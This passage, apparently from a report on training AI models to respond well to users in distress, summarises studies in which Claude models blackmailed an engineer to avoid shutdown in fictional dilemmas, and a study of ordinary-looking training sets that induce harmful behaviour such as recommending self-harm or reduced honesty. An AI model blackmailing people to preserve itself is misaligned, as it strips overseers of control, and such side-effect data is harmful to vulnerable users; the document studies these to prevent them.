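Developers can't write an example for every way a person might reveal distress, so a correction has to work on messages unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a different kind of misbehavior. They gave Claude models fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

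Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced its bad behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it.

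In a third dataset, users faced dilemmas of their own and asked Claude for advice, so the AI had no wrong action to resist. This dataset produced about the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. For crisis replies, a comparable dataset might contain conversations in which worried users ask how to answer a friend who seems suicidal. The model would have to explain why asking a question might help and why giving only a phone number might not.

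The experiment doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference, because the better replies were also more thoughtful and more carefully written. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Blackmail dilemmas also differ from conversations with people in despair, because a model usually has one clearly wrong action to avoid in the dilemmas but can fail a suicidal person in several opposite ways.

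Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but the dilemmas in which it misbehaved involved an AI acting on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning.

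If crisis replies work the same way, post-training would control the model's answers to familiar disclosures, while pretraining would have more influence on unfamiliar ones. A plain statement of suicidal intent is probably well covered by post-training, but a message in a community's insider language, late in a conversation about something else, may not be.

Post-training can also introduce new faults. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small training sets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a project led by the research organisation Transluce). They found 6,575 such sets for eight kinds of behaviour, including recommending self-harm. Of these sets, 72% had a similar effect on all five other models they tried.

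People find these effects hard to predict. When 21 machine-learning researchers read examples from the datasets and guessed each dataset's effect, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so a developer could use a model to screen new training data, but it would still miss some problems.

The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. They used models with at most 14 billion parameters and tested only single replies. They also searched deliberately for harmful effects, so their collection doesn't show how often ordinary data causes them. They do cite a case from practice, in which a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Any company that adapts a model, even for customer service, should therefore retest the model's replies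 to distress afterwards.

### Comparing the three remedies

Post-training is the easiest of the three remedies to revise and the only one with direct evidence on how models reply to distressed users. That evidence comes mostly from developers' own tests, along with the small experiments that trained finished models on Reddit replies. *Alignment Pretraining* found that changes to pretraining data can still affect behaviour after post-training, so they may be most useful in situations that a developer's post-training examples don't cover.

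| | Filtering | Reweighting or rewriting | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What the model can learn; works best on specific facts, such as method details | Which kinds of reply the base model finds likely | Which replies the assistant gives, with most knowledge left in place |
| Cost | High, because it requires new pretraining | Moderate in midtraining, high throughout pretraining; good conversations are scarce | Usually the least computing, but needs clinicians' time and repeated tests |
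| Speed of revision | Slow; usually waits for the next pretrained model | Faster if the developer saved a copy from before midtraining | Weeks; seven separated OpenAI's August and October 2025 versions |
| Evidence on distress itself | None; the nearest comes from biology, medicine and toxic language | None; the nearest comes from AI behaviour and harmful requests | Developers' tests and small experiments, with little on whether models withdraw |
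| Main failure | Removes disclosures and recovery stories along with harmful text | Can teach false claims of experience or false cheer | Gains can slip in new models, long conversations and unfamiliar messages |
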